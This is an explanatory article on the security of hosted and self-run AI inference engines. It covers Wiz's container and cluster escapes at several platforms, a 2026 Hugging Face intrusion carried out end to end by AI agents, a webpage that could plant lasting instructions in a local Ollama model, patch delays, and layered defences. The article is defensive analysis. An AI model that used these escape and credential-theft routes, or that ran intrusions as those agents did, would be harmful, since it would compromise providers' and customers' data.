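In 2024, Wiz published studies of the platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Its researchers signed in as customers and used normal features to run their own programs on the providers' machines. They therefore tested only how far a hostile program could get once it was running.

All three platforms ran customers' programs in containers managed by Kubernetes. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the network, but the containers on one machine share an operating system.

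Wiz researchers uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face and found that its container could query an Amazon service that gives each machine its identity. With that identity, they could pose as the machine, list the programs running in the cluster and read stored secrets. Wiz says this would have given them access to other customers' models.

Wiz's researchers found another weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. While the platform was building their application, they could connect to an internal store of container images, the file packages that containers start from. The store also held other customers' images, and the researchers could have overwritten any of them. Wiz recommended blocking containers from the identity service and requiring a login for the image store. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the repairs and began using Wiz's monitoring product,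 so Wiz had a commercial interest in the problem.

Replicate lets customers upload models packaged as containers. In *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz reports that its researchers' container shared a network with another container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a Redis data store holding a queue of requests from many customers. The researchers had no password for Redis, but they could insert commands into the other container's connection, which was already logged in. They made the platform send them the prompt and answer from a queued request, and showed that they could change the answer. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have accessed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. It reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly.

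SAP AI Core is a service on which businesses train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers used an account with basic permissions to submit a job with its own configuration file. A network filter should have confined the job, but SAP had not blocked two settings that let it bypass the filter. Several internal services behind the filter required no login. Six file stores contained customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number. The researchers also sent commands to a software installation tool, which gave them administrator rights over the whole cluster.

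Those rights extended to the keys that customers had stored for outside services, such as their accounts on Amazon's cloud. The researchers confirmed this with the keys from their own account. They reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and in February they bypassed SAP's first fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all of them by 15 May.

The people who set up SAP's internal services assumed, as the developers of vLLM and Ray did, that only trusted programs can reach the internal network. That assumption is risky on a platform whose customers run their own programs next to those services.

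### From one engine to other customers

An attacker who takes over an inference engine is in much the same position as Wiz's researchers were, with a program running in a container on the provider's machines. An ordinary request that exploits a flaw in a file parser, such as the vLLM video flaw CVE-2026-22778, could give the attacker control of one engine. A weakness in the container or the network could then let the attacker reach other customers.

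Wiz's research on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit shows that containers can fail in this way. GPU services use the toolkit to connect containers to a machine's GPUs. The toolkit does part of this with the machine's own privileges, before the usual restrictions on the container take effect. In CVE-2024-0132, a hostile image could make the toolkit give the container access to all the machine's files. According to Wiz, an attacker could then take control of the whole machine.

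Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at Wiz, used the flaw on live services at Replicate and DigitalOcean. On the machine at Replicate, they found a password to the central request queue, which Wiz had previously reached by another route. At DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, through which they could have accessed customers' models, source code and secrets. Wiz says that several cloud providers were vulnerable, and that in some cases the flaw let it compromise an entire cluster shared by many customers.

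NVIDIA's first patch, version 1.16.2, only partly fixed the problem, and version 1.17.4 completed the fix. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a second escape, CVE-2025-23266, which gives a hostile container full control of the machine. It has a severity score of 9.0 and affects versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz advises providers to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

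These escapes do not combine easily with the video attack. Both escapes require a hostile container image, because the toolkit's vulnerable code runs when a container starts. An engine that is already running was started from the provider's own image, so an attacker who took it over with a video would still have to make the platform start an altered image, perhaps by overwriting one in an unprotected store like the one at Hugging Face.

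The network weaknesses are more relevant to a hijacked engine. At Hugging Face, a program needed no special privileges in its container to query the identity service, so a hijacked engine could probably have queried it too. The Replicate attack required unusually broad network privileges and the SAP attack required control over a job's settings, and a hijacked engine might have neither. An attacker's most likely route from an engine to the rest of a platform is therefore a badly configured network or an exposed credential, rather than an escape through the toolkit.

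An attacker who breaches a shared engine doesn't need a second weakness to reach the other customers whose requests it is handling. Those customers' data can also leak without an attack. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) reports that a KV cache bug in Cloudflare's hosted model service put other customers' data in 155 responses.

### A similar attack on a live platform

Attackers carried out something close to this two-step attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the platform. The attackers then took control of the machine itself, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. AI agents ran the operation from start to finish, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of their actions. Elastic,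 which sells security software, adds, based on a later timeline, that the attackers used the dataset processor first to read files and then to run code.

The attackers moved from one container to a machine and then to a cluster, a route similar to the one Wiz had found on the same platform two years earlier. They got in through software that prepares datasets rather than through an inference engine. But a dataset, like a video sent to an inference engine, is a file that the provider's software opens for a stranger.

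There appears to be no published case of anyone taking over an inference engine on a live managed service with an ordinary request and then reaching other customers. Researchers have taken over engines this way on servers they ran themselves, and both researchers and attackers have moved from one container to much of a live platform. An attack that combined the two steps is plausible, but its success would depend on how the provider had set up its network.

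Hugging Face disclosed that the attackers had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with public models, but at the time of the disclosure it did not yet know whether the attackers had reached customers' data. It closed the two entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

### Flaws that may not have required an account

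Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for accessing OpenAI's models, had a flaw that an attacker may have been able to exploit without an account. MITRE's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-53767, classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. According to the rating, the attack is easy to carry out over the internet, needs no privileges, could cause serious loss of confidentiality and integrity, and could affect systems beyond the faulty component.

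Microsoft disclosed almost nothing else, and its description of the flaw only repeats the title. Customers cannot tell from the description which part of the service made the forged requests, which addresses that part could reach or whose data was at risk. The flaw might have been in a function that fetches pictures for a model, as in vLLM, or in a management command unrelated to inference.

The rating also doesn't show whether an attacker needed to log in. A flaw can have a CVSS rating of "none" for required privileges even when attackers need an account, if they can create one themselves. Azure has open sign-up, so exploiting the flaw may still have required an account.

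*CVE-2025-53767* (2025), the security company STAR Labs' entry for the flaw, lists an official fix, no proven attack code and no exploitation. CISA had also recorded no exploitation six days after publication. The flaw existed only in Microsoft's hosted service, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not check the repair.

A provider can also expose its customers' data without any flaw in an engine. In October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), researchers at Cybernews found that a storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, also mentions business documents. Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the files. People can reach the chats in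 such a bucket without sending the model a request, so even perfect separation between engines would not protect those chats.

### How attackers got into managed platforms in October 2026

Most of the recent break-ins at AI platforms had little to do with inference engines. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz listed nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and added three more in the first days of November. Three of the first nine traced their incidents to stolen credentials, and others suspected a build system, an outside supplier or an old system. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw that linked the attacks.

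Fireworks AI, one of the nine, runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions by criminals seeking money. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, they stole customers' secrets. Later that month, they broke into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach billing records and datasets.

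Fireworks said that the breaches affected a "limited number of customer accounts", but the coverage of its notice gives no figure. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, Fireworks found no evidence that the attackers had obtained prompts or answers from its inference service, which does not keep them by default. The attackers did take parts of some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights.

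However, Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) states that the stolen data included transcripts of chats with its assistant, from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Notion had used Fireworks to classify these chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Both companies' statements can be true if Fireworks stored the transcripts as a dataset, separately from live requests. A provider's promise not to keep prompts protects customers only if it covers every service they use.

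Notion learned the extent of the theft in stages. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems on 3 November and deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have accessed customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which dataset they had taken.

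The damage also spread to systems outside Fireworks. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, summarises what two other customers reported:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker with Fireworks' valid credentials read driver's licence data there, without setting off Uber's alerts.
- Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. The records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace.

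Attackers can also run up bills with stolen keys. Read and McCarthy tracked two business customers' keys taken in one of these breaches. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. A few days later, one was used to send about 800,000 requests to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, about 90% of which succeeded.

These cases are evidence of how much damage a platform breach can do, but not of how often an ordinary request causes one. They also show that a customer's loss depends partly on what the customer has stored with the provider and what its keys give access to.

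### What one successful attack can reach

Suppose an attacker uses the video flaw to take over the engine that answers the small firm's questions about photos. The table shows what the attacker could then reach in each kind of deployment.

| Where the engine runs | Within reach from the engine itself | Within reach if the attacker gets further |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own server | The firm's prompts and pictures, its chatbot visitors' conversations, and keys supplied at start-up | The firm's internal network and any cloud account that those keys open |
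| Dedicated managed machines | The firm's prompts and pictures, and any keys the provider gave the engine | The provider's internal systems and other customers' data |
| Shared managed machines | Recent prompts and pictures from every customer using that copy of the engine, and any keys the provider gave it | The provider's internal systems and the data of customers on other machines |

When a firm runs the engine on its own server, a breach can expose data that has nothing to do with AI. An engine on the office network may be able to connect to the accounts database or the file server, even if nobody intended it to. In August 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were reaching internal addresses and stealing credentials through a request-forgery flaw in MLflow, a related tool for managing machine-learning projects. A breached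 gateway such as LiteLLM can also give attackers access to the firm's accounts with model providers and, as The Hacker News reports, to the cloud account behind the gateway.

Moving the engine to a managed service normally takes it off the firm's network, so an attacker who controls the engine has no direct path to the accounts database. The firm loses this advantage if it gives the provider a key to the firm's systems, as Uber and Cursor did.

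Dedicated machines separate only the customers' engines. If those customers share a login system, an image store or a queue, an attacker who reaches one of these may still be able to reach other customers. At Replicate, each model ran in its own container, but a single queue held requests from many customers.

On shared machines, the immediate loss depends on how many customers use the same copy of the engine. Assigning each customer to only a few copies would therefore limit the damage from a takeover or a stalled engine.

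### Chance and size

A deployment can suffer frequent small breaches or rare large ones. To compare them, multiply the chance of a breach in a year by the loss it would cause:

expected loss = chance × loss

With invented numbers for the small firm, the result might look like this:

| Deployment | Chance per year | Loss to the firm | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server, connected to the office network | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
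| Own server, isolated from the office network | 3% | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Shared managed service | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |

The managed service has a much lower expected loss than the connected server but a slightly higher one than the isolated server. Both of the firm's own servers have the same 3% chance of a breach, so the isolated server ranks ahead of the managed service only because isolation makes a breach cost less. The chance of a breach matters just as much. If the firm leaves the isolated server open to the internet without a key and the chance rises to 10%, its expected loss becomes $10,000, which is higher than the managed service's.

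A provider can also reduce the size of a breach. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like this firm, and the 2% is the chance of a breach that reaches all of them. Halving the chance would reduce each firm's expected loss from $4,000 to $2,000. If the provider instead separated its customers well enough that a breach reached only 10 of them, picked at random, each firm's expected loss would be

2% × 10/1,000 × $200,000 = $40

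Better separation would therefore help far more than keeping slightly more attackers out. This is why the flaws Wiz found are serious even though its researchers had legitimate accounts.

Figures on how far real breaches spread are hard to find. Wiz's studies describe everything an attacker could have reached, which is an upper limit on the size of a breach. The attackers at Fireworks took data from a limited number of accounts, but customers cannot tell whether good separation between accounts stopped them or they already had what they wanted. The list of platforms breached in October can't be used to estimate the probability of a breach, because it doesn't include the number of similar platforms that avoided one.

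The chance of a breach and its size also affect each other. A platform that holds thousands of customers' keys is worth more effort to attack than one firm's server, so it may attract more capable attackers. The expected loss leaves out some harm to customers when a provider fails. Zeabur, another of the nine platforms on Read and McCarthy's list, is shutting down because of its breach, so even customers whose data was safe will have to find another provider.

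## Who can repair these flaws, and how quickly

The chance of a breach depends partly on how long a server runs with a flaw that its developers have already fixed. On a managed service, one provider can update every engine. On single-operator servers, each operator has to hear about the fix, install it and restart the software. For more than two months, most operators had little chance of hearing about the fix for Bleeding Llama, the flaw that let strangers copy an Ollama server's memory.

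### The Ollama fix that few people heard about

Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives most of the dates below. The last is the date of Cyera's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama shares a fix and asks Attias to request a CVE number |
| 26 February | Attias warns Ollama that operators will stay exposed unless it labels the release as a security update |
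| 2 and 26 March | Two requests to MITRE for a CVE number get no reply |
| 26 April | Attias turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign CVE numbers |
| 28 April | Echo assigns the number |
| 1 May | Echo publishes the record |
| 5 May | Cyera publishes its report |

Ollama's developers had a fix within 23 days and released it in version 0.17.1. Operators waited another 65 days for a public record explaining why the update mattered. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), a bulletin for people who run Ollama, reports that the original release notes did not mention a security flaw.

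Because Ollama's code is public, a skilled attacker could find a quietly fixed flaw by comparing the old and new versions, while few operators read code changes. This weakens the case for fixing flaws quietly, which is that an announcement also tells attackers where to look. GCVE (2026) records no exploitation, but this is only weak reassurance because, as NewMaxx points out, the attack causes no crash and leaves no errors in the server's log.

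Operators who followed the news could also have been misled about whether a fix existed. On 22 April, the CERT Coordination Center published Jeremy Brown's report of what looks like the same weakness, and listed no confirmed fix. If it is the same weakness, a fix had already been available for eight weeks.

National agencies can pass on such warnings only after somebody has published them. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* tells operators to update Ollama and put it behind a firewall, and cites a news article as its source. No single agency can reach most operators either. Cornelißen reports that of the 7,675 open Ollama servers Rapid7 found in November, 1,306 were in Germany, 1,130 in China and 1,097 in the United States.

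There appears to be no public count of how many Ollama servers have the fix. Such a count should be possible, because Ollama servers return their version number to anyone who can reach them, and Hou and colleagues collected about 22,500 version numbers this way in 2025.

An update also can't undo a theft, so NewMaxx advises anyone whose older server was reachable to replace every key the Ollama process could read and to search network logs for models sent to an unfamiliar registry. The update has no effect until the operator restarts the server, because the old program keeps running in memory.

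### Repeated repairs in vLLM

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the video flaw that let a client take over the server. An operator who installed that version and then stopped updating would have missed several later repairs.

| First fixed version | Flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.13.0 | Some embeddings could place numbers outside their array |
| 0.14.1 | A hostile video could take over the server, and some links could bypass the list of allowed domains |
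| 0.22.0 | A malformed header could bypass the key check |
| 0.25.0 | A picture could exhaust the server's memory when it ran certain models |
| 0.26.0 | The check on embeddings could fail when the server was busy |
| 0.30.0 | A malformed cache salt could crash an engine connected to LMCache |

Some of these versions corrected incomplete earlier repairs. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) warned on 8 January that the first repair of the embedding flaw had only turned the feature off without fixing the cause, so the server could still crash if an operator turned the feature back on.

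Operators who update regularly are often protected from a flaw before they hear of it. When Ferris reported the picture flaw on 26 October, the fix in vLLM 0.25.0 was already more than a month old, since The Hacker News dates the later version 0.30.0 to 22 September. An operator who updated only after hearing of a flaw would have been exposed all that time.

Regular updates did not protect operators from a remote code execution flaw in LMCache, the program that stores KV caches for engines. Every recent version had the flaw when the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October. According to OffSeq, a fix was available in version 0.5.6 by 16 October. That version no longer uses pickle, the format that can carry instructions, and its container images no longer run the program as root. It also changes the format of messages between machines, so operators probably have to update the cache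 server and the engines together.

That version may leave other flaws unfixed. vuln.today lists a patch for this flaw but none for four others made public the same day, including one that lets a stranger run scripts. The Hacker News reports that test releases of 0.5.6 had already made one of the exposed interfaces private by default.

llama.cpp's developers did better. They released the fix for its flaw on 24 November, and the public learned of the flaw two days later, according to Faisal. Operators who acted on the news could install the fix at once.

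### The risk of updating immediately

An update can itself contain malware. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new flaws in the LiteLLM gateway and urged users to patch immediately. Eight days later, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reported that someone had put malware into LiteLLM 1.107.0. The malware stole cloud logins and AI keys from people who installed that version from the usual public sources.

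Waiting a few days before each update would avoid some poisoned releases, because other users may discover them first. But the first attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy came within 13 hours of the advisory. An operator can reduce both risks by cutting off access to the faulty function first, which requires no new software, and then installing the update once others have tried it. NewMaxx recommends the same order for Ollama, partly because the next flaw in an open server will be just as easy to reach.

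### What a provider can do, and what its customers find out

A provider that runs thousands of engines knows which version each one uses. It needs only one team to read the advisories, and until a fix is available, it can turn off a feature or close a port on all its machines. During the nine days when LMCache had no fix, a provider could have protected all its customers this way, including those who had never heard of LMCache.

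Providers can be slow to repair flaws. Many companies package an engine inside their own products and must work out whether a flaw affects their version before they can fix it. Chainguard sells container images that it promises to keep free of known flaws. Its advisory *CGA-mf24-6wjj-6p7q* lists a vLLM flaw in its LMCache package as "under investigation".

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* is more informative about which models make customers vulnerable and what customers can do before they have a fix. Some vLLM code for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, ran programs supplied with the model even if the operator had forbidden it. The attack requires a malicious model rather than an ordinary request. Red Hat names two affected products and advises customers to load only models they trust and to restrict access to outside model repositories.

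Customers can use that advice because they install Red Hat's software themselves. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see which engine or version answers a request, so they can't tell whether a vLLM advisory applies. When Microsoft fixed the flaw in Azure OpenAI in 2025, its notice did not identify the faulty part. Customers may also be slow to learn about an attack. It took six days for Notion to find out from Fireworks which of its data had been stolen.

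A provider has a good reason to keep its engine versions private, since attackers could use a version number to work out which flaws to try. But it could promise to install critical fixes within a fixed number of days, and to tell customers if it finds that anyone exploited a flaw. Neither promise would help an attacker, and a large customer may be able to get both into its contract.

### Which attacks each defence stops

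Several defences work without a patch, and some also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

A reverse proxy forwards only requests whose paths are on a list. If the list contains only the chat path, the proxy blocks the vLLM functions that need no key and the Ollama commands used in Bleeding Llama, but not the vLLM video attack, which arrives as a chat request. To stop that attack, the proxy would have to inspect the request body and reject links to media. It should also require a login, because otherwise strangers can still use the model for free.

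Few exposed servers seem to have such a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI interfaces, of which 2% required authentication at the web server. The true share may be higher, because a proxy that reveals nothing before login can hide the engine from a scanner.

A private network prevents outsiders from connecting and is the main protection for ports that have no login, such as those with the LMCache and llama.cpp flaws. However, every machine on the network can use those ports, so an attacker who takes over one employee's laptop can run code on the cache server. A private network also does not protect an engine from requests that a public chatbot forwards to it.

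An allowlist for media addresses stops server-side request forgery by refusing links to sites the operator has not approved. An approved site could still redirect the server to a forbidden address, so the vLLM developers suggest turning off redirects too. The allowlist does little against hostile files. The example in the developers' guide permits Wikimedia's upload server and GitHub, where members of the public can upload files. Clients can also include some files, such as audio, in the request itself, so the server has no link to check.

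A firewall that blocks outbound traffic lets the engine answer requests but not open connections. In the Bleeding Llama attack, the stolen memory would have stayed on the server because Ollama couldn't have sent the model to the attacker's registry. The firewall has to block connections to internal addresses too, or forged requests can still reach the operator's databases. An attacker who controls the engine can still hide stolen data in its answers. Blocking outbound traffic also stops the engine from downloading models and pictures, so the operator has to supply both another way.

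Running the engine in a container with few privileges limits what a hijacked engine can do to the rest of the machine, but the attacker can still read everything in the engine's memory, including prompts and keys. Helper processes need separate protection because, on Linux, a process can often read the start-up settings of other processes under the same user account, and these may include passwords. The vLLM developers therefore suggest separate accounts when an operator trusts some processes less than others. They also warn that an optional tool runs model-written code in a container that may be able to reach the internal network.

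Limits on each user's requests and tokens keep one person from using up the server or the budget. They work against people who want free answers and prompts that make a model reason for too long. They don't stop an attack that needs only one hostile file, and they would barely have slowed the client that stalled eight others with a few valid requests.

Dedicated machines stop other tenants from timing the customer's cache, stalling its engine, changing its answers or reading its memory after a takeover. They don't protect the customer's own staff and visitors from each other or keep attackers out of the provider's shared systems.

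### A hobbyist with Ollama

A student who runs Ollama on a Windows laptop controls the version, the models and the port. If Ollama accepts connections only from the laptop, nobody on the internet can reach it directly. But the student may have exposed it without realising, for example by forwarding a port from a container or by setting up a public tunnel for a demonstration and forgetting about it. To use the model from a phone, the student can connect through a private network such as Tailscale and keep the port closed to everyone else.

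Other programs on the laptop can still reach Ollama. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how one way of connecting NVIDIA's NemoClaw to Ollama on Windows exposed Ollama to web pages. A page could use DNS rebinding, which attackers could also use against Ray, to add lasting instructions to the student's model.

Researchers at the security company Striga found that Ollama's Windows updater did not check who had made an update before installing it. An attacker who could tamper with the updater's traffic could make the laptop run a program at every login, The Hacker News reports. Striga told Ollama in January, and NewMaxx had found no published fix by 10 May. Automatic updates would normally be the best choice for someone who doesn't read security news, but NewMaxx advised turning them off for Ollama and removing it from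 the programs that start at login.

Attacking the updater is much harder than sending a request to an open port, because the attacker has to control the update server's reply. But as long as the port is closed, a late update does the student little harm, so updating by hand is reasonable until Ollama repairs the updater. The student still has to trust Ollama's developers to fix flaws and announce the fixes.

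### A hospital with its own vLLM server

Now consider a hospital that runs vLLM so that patient records stay in the building. Doctors use it through an internal application that summarises notes and describes scans. The hospital can combine most of the defences:

- The proxy accepts only chat requests, and only from the application.
- The server may fetch pictures from the hospital's own archive and can't open any other connection.
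- The model does not accept video, and embeddings stay switched off.
- Each doctor has a separate login, a usage limit and a secret cache salt.

With these settings, neither the video flaw nor the embedding flaw would have required an emergency update, because the server never runs the faulty code. To make that judgement, the hospital needs an up-to-date list of the features it uses.

A flaw in the picture decoder would be more urgent. Suppose the hospital installs updates once a week and an advisory appears at a random time. The chance that the next update comes within 13 hours, as quickly as the first attack on Sysdig's decoy, is

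13 / (7 × 24) ≈ 8%

In the other 92% of cases, the server would still have the flaw when attackers started trying to exploit it. Attackers could not reach the server from the internet, so the hospital would probably have time to test the update, unless patients can send pictures to the application. If they can, an employee should be able to switch off uploads within hours, even at weekends.

The hospital controls when it updates, but it has to trust the people who write vLLM and the image libraries, and the public registries that distribute them. If it buys vLLM as part of a product such as Red Hat's, it also has to wait for that supplier to release updates. A doctor's infected computer is another risk, because it can send anything the application accepts.

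### A company on a shared service

Finally, a company that uses a shared service to answer customers' questions can't install any of the fixes in the vLLM table. It can give each application its own key, cap spending and restrict what each visitor may send. It can also remove names from prompts before sending them, delete datasets it no longer needs and withhold the keys to its own systems from the provider. These measures reduce the loss from a breach, whichever flaw causes it.

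The company can check a few of the provider's claims. It can use two of its own accounts to test whether the service shares a prefix cache between customers. The most expensive tests by Gu and colleagues cost less than $10 each. The company has no similar way to test whether the provider has repaired the video flaw, and trying the attack on a live service would endanger other customers and probably be illegal.

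If the company doesn't want to share an engine, it can pay for dedicated machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared service charges $0.50 per million tokens, a dedicated GPU costs $3 an hour, and the company uses 200 million tokens a month. The monthly costs are then

shared: 200 × $0.50 = $100

dedicated: 730 hours × $3 = $2,190

The company would pay about $2,100 more a month for dedicated machines, which keep other tenants off its engine. That is hard to justify for questions about opening hours, but may be worthwhile if the prompts contain contracts or medical details. Dedicated and shared service would cost the same at about 4.4 billion tokens a month, if one GPU could handle that much work. Even with dedicated machines, the company would still depend on the provider to update the engine and report any break-in.
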